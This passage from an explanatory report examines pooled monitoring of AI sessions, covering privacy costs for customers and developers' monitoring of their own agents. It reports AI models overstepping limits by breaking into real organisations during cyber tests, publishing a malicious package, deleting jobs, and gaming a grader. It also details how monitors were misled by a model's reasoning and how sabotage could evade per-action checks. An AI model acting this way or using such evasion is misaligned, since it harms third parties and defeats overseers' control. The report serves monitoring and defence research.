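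The regulation applies to financial institutions and certain other businesses, not to AI companies as such. But the same objections would apply to a shared database of everyone's AI conversations, which can reveal even more than payments do. Article 75 suggests an alternative: each company looks for suspects in its own records and shares only those cases. This would have worked for the dating-app operation, where Anthropic had strong evidence it could pass on to the other providers. It would fail against an attacker who gave each company too little evidence to raise suspicion.

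### Arguments for and against pooling

Pooled monitoring often protects people who have no account with the AI company. Hackers who use agents to steal medical records or passwords violate their victims' privacy far more directly than an automated scan violates a user's. Pooling can also protect users, for instance by revealing that someone is using a customer's stolen key.

Pooling sessions gives a monitor more evidence, which can also reduce mistakes. In one of Brown and colleagues' comparisons, pooling halved the number of false alarms without missing more attacks. An innocent user might reasonably prefer a monitor that stores more of their data if it interrupts them less often. The main alternatives also reduce privacy. Checking identity documents, for example, forces people to reveal who they are before they have done anything suspicious.

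The strongest civil-liberties objection to pooling is that it treats everyone as a potential suspect. A pooled monitor searches everyone's sessions for a reason to suspect someone, while police normally need a reason before they search a particular person's papers. Machines do most of the reading, but this may not reassure someone who asks about an abortion, an abusive partner or a protest. People who know that a company keeps and compares their questions may decide not to ask them, and a false positive rate doesn't measure that harm.

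Mistakes also affect some groups more than others, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis found with Telegram channels from different communities. Members of a union or a religious group may share wording, concerns and deadlines, which makes them resemble a campaign. A tool that finds people working together towards a harmful goal can also find people working towards any other goal. A government that had the stored conversations could use the same monitor to list protest organisers by running a new search.

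Bargaining power also affects who gets privacy. Large banks helped design Anthropic's new safeguards and can keep their records in their own storage. Someone with a free account can't negotiate, although their questions may be just as sensitive.

The case for pooling is much stronger for some harms than for others. Keeping thirty days of records seems reasonable if it improves the chance of stopping an attack on a hospital. It is harder to justify for catching distillers, when the main victim is the company that keeps the records. A company can therefore require a separate decision before anyone searches security records for commercial violations. It could also publish how many innocent people's conversations its reviewers opened per confirmed campaign, so that outsiders could judge whether the searches were proportionate.

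## Watching a developer's own AI agents

Companies that develop AI models also use them internally as agents that write code, run experiments and manage computing clusters. Monitoring these agents raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring customers, though the records still include what employees typed. The stakes can be high because some of these agents work on the code and data used to build future models.

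A developer can argue that such an agent is safe because it is incapable of serious harm, because it has no inclination to cause any, or because the measures around it would stop it if it tried. Bowman (2025) discusses these three pillars of capability, alignment and control in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The capability argument is weakening because current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. AI control researchers work on the control argument by testing whether access limits, code reviews and monitors would still prevent serious harm if a model were working against its developer.

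### Every session has the same suspect

Linkage is easy here, but it doesn't narrow the search, because the honest sessions come from the same model as any harmful ones.

Copies of a model also tend to act alike. In one of the incidents described below, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same outside company, and none stopped after recognising that the company was real. If four customers had done this, an investigator would suspect a shared plan. Copies of a model can act alike without communicating, so similarity between their sessions is weak evidence of coordination. One bad session is still a strong reason to check the others.

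Confirmed cases are rare, so developers have few real examples for testing their monitors. Developers also often use a related model as the monitor, which may then have the same weaknesses as the agent it watches.

### What pooling adds to checks on single actions

Many control measures judge one action at a time, such as a command that an agent is about to run. An agent could stay below their thresholds by spreading small acts of sabotage over many sessions. Anthropic tested a version of this for its April 2026 risk update by training a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked in several contexts that shared a memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, but its monitoring of agents at work detected it. That monitoring begins by judging pieces of agents' work separately, so the result supports watching agents over long periods more than it supports pooling evidence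 across sessions.

Comparing runs helps more directly with rare behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report. Someone who ran the challenge once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

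Patterns across tasks can also reveal a problem in training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February 2026 that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. A single note would have looked like a quirk, but because the habit appeared across tasks, Anthropic concluded that the model had learned to please a grader and undid three days of training. An AI company has no such remedy for a hostile customer, whom it can only refuse or ban.

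### A hundred chances to catch one model

Slow sabotage gives even a weak monitor many chances. Suppose a monitor has a 2% chance of catching each of 100 harmful acts, and the chances are independent:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.98^100 = 1 − 0.13 = 87%

One catch may be enough, because the developer can then search everything else the model has done.

The 2% could also be an average across forms of sabotage that the monitor catches at very different rates. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's sabotage takes a form the monitor never recognises, and a 10% chance that it takes a form the monitor catches 20% of the time. The average is still 2% per act. But if all 100 acts take the same form, the chance of catching at least one is only about 10%, and a thousand acts wouldn't raise it. Copies with the same training might well choose the same form.

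Anthropic's August risk report uses a version of the optimistic argument. A model trying to cause serious harm would probably make several attempts, many of those attempts would occur in monitored traffic, the monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then step in. The argument holds only if the monitors' failures are reasonably independent. Anthropic sets the same condition for letting models supervise each other, and it acknowledges that some strategies could defeat its monitor almost every time if a model knew them.

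Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing to check whether Claude models were covering for each other. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores, and they saw no sign of deliberate tampering. But even without colluding, two models with similar training may share a blind spot because both accept the same excuse.

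Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which may teach them to hide what they are really doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit this tendency if developers start training them from the affected models. A monitor that relies on written reasoning could then miss the same things in several generations of models.

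### How much of the work developers check

A developer could in principle log everything its agents do, but monitors read only part of it. The first two columns below come from the August summary. The others show the chance of catching a single harmful act and the chance of catching at least one of 100, assuming the monitor independently flags 80% of the harmful acts it reads, which is an invented figure.

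| Anthropic's internal traffic | Share monitored | One act | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from common agent software | All | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 4% | 98% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 0.16% | 15% |
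| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.016% | 1.6% |

The lower rows somewhat understate coverage of long sessions, because some monitors read a sampled reply together with the conversation before it. About half of the text from common agent software reaches such a monitor at some point. Sampling barely reduces the chance of noticing a habit that appears a hundred times in well-covered traffic, but it makes a single act easy to miss.

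All of this review happened after the agents had acted. In April, a second stage discarded 95% of the fuller monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. When Anthropic planted five harmful transcripts in a day of traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them.

OpenAI also reviewed its coding agents' work afterwards. Its monitor covered tens of millions of sessions over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some they hadn't. This comparison is a useful check on recall, but only for misbehaviour that employees can notice.

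Some agents weren't monitored at all, and a developer can't link sessions that are missing from its logs. In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company learned about the sub-agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

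### How four break-ins came to light

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

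In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic says its first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in that had happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training, other tests and sub-agents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read. A person spending 20 minutes on each of those would have needed about 1,500 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

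Finding four known cases again is a weak test of recall. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The investigators also already knew what these cases looked like. The first scan was designed to find internet access, so the search provides little evidence about subtler sabotage inside Anthropic's own code.

The incidents didn't strictly require pooling. Any contact with the internet from a supposedly sealed test should raise an alarm in a single session, but Anthropic had mostly reviewed its tests by sampling transcripts afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), uses this against the argument that the company would catch a misbehaving model at least once, since it didn't notice the open connection until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. (He writes that the models had internet access in all 141,006 runs, but these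 were the runs in which Anthropic thought access was possible.)

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

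Anthropic later ran its after-the-fact monitor, based on the related model Claude Opus 4.8, on this transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An earlier version had also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, so adding up flags over the whole session would probably have revealed nothing. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

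In another case, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model's reasoning eventually identified it, so removing the reasoning would have prevented the alert. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, so that the same excuse is less likely to mislead both.

The Mythos 5 case also led investigators to search the training records for episodes in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They found this in about one training episode in 4,000, concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks, but it couldn't identify a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

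### Failures that no single agent causes

Some harm arises even when no agent does anything a monitor would flag. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, knowing that no solution could do both.

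With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 5 or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

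The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers tended to stay within their own parts of the project. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, discover that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis, but they explained the recommender results much less clearly.

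One programmer's transcript shows an agent finishing its assigned job. A monitor has to check all nine transcripts to find the fault, which is that no agent tested the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer yes-or-no questions about each agent, such as whether it had tested the complete software, and then checked whether the answer was yes for any agent on the team. This is Magnet's inventory in reverse, because the warning sign is an item still missing at the end. However, the model answering the questions had access to each run's outcome, which would make its job easier than a live monitor's.

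Having the agents review each other's work or share a group chat didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with deliberately conflicting goals, so other teams of agents may need different fixes.

### Slow sabotage and fast harm

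One reason to review agents' work after deployment is that earlier tests can miss problems. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that developers should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling.

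Pooled review is well suited to catching harm that builds up slowly. If an agent gradually weakens safety research or hides flaws in code for a later model to use, the developer may have weeks to notice the pattern and undo the work. Pooled review is a poor defence against fast harm, such as an agent deleting data or copying a model to an outside computer. The PyPI package did its damage in about an hour, and Anthropic learned of it only from the July search.

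Stopping fast harm requires a check before the action runs. In August Anthropic deployed a live monitor for its tests that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it built them with those incidents in mind. An older classifier, which checks coding agents' actions for customers, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the third model's, possibly because the third model's session looked like an ordinary security exercise.

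Live checks and pooled review can therefore support each other. A search of old sessions can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to block, and the developer can then add it to the live check. Because copies of a model tend to act alike, one confirmed case can also justify restricting all of them at once, whereas restricting all customers over one customer's case would be hard to defend. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found signs of internet access in its search.
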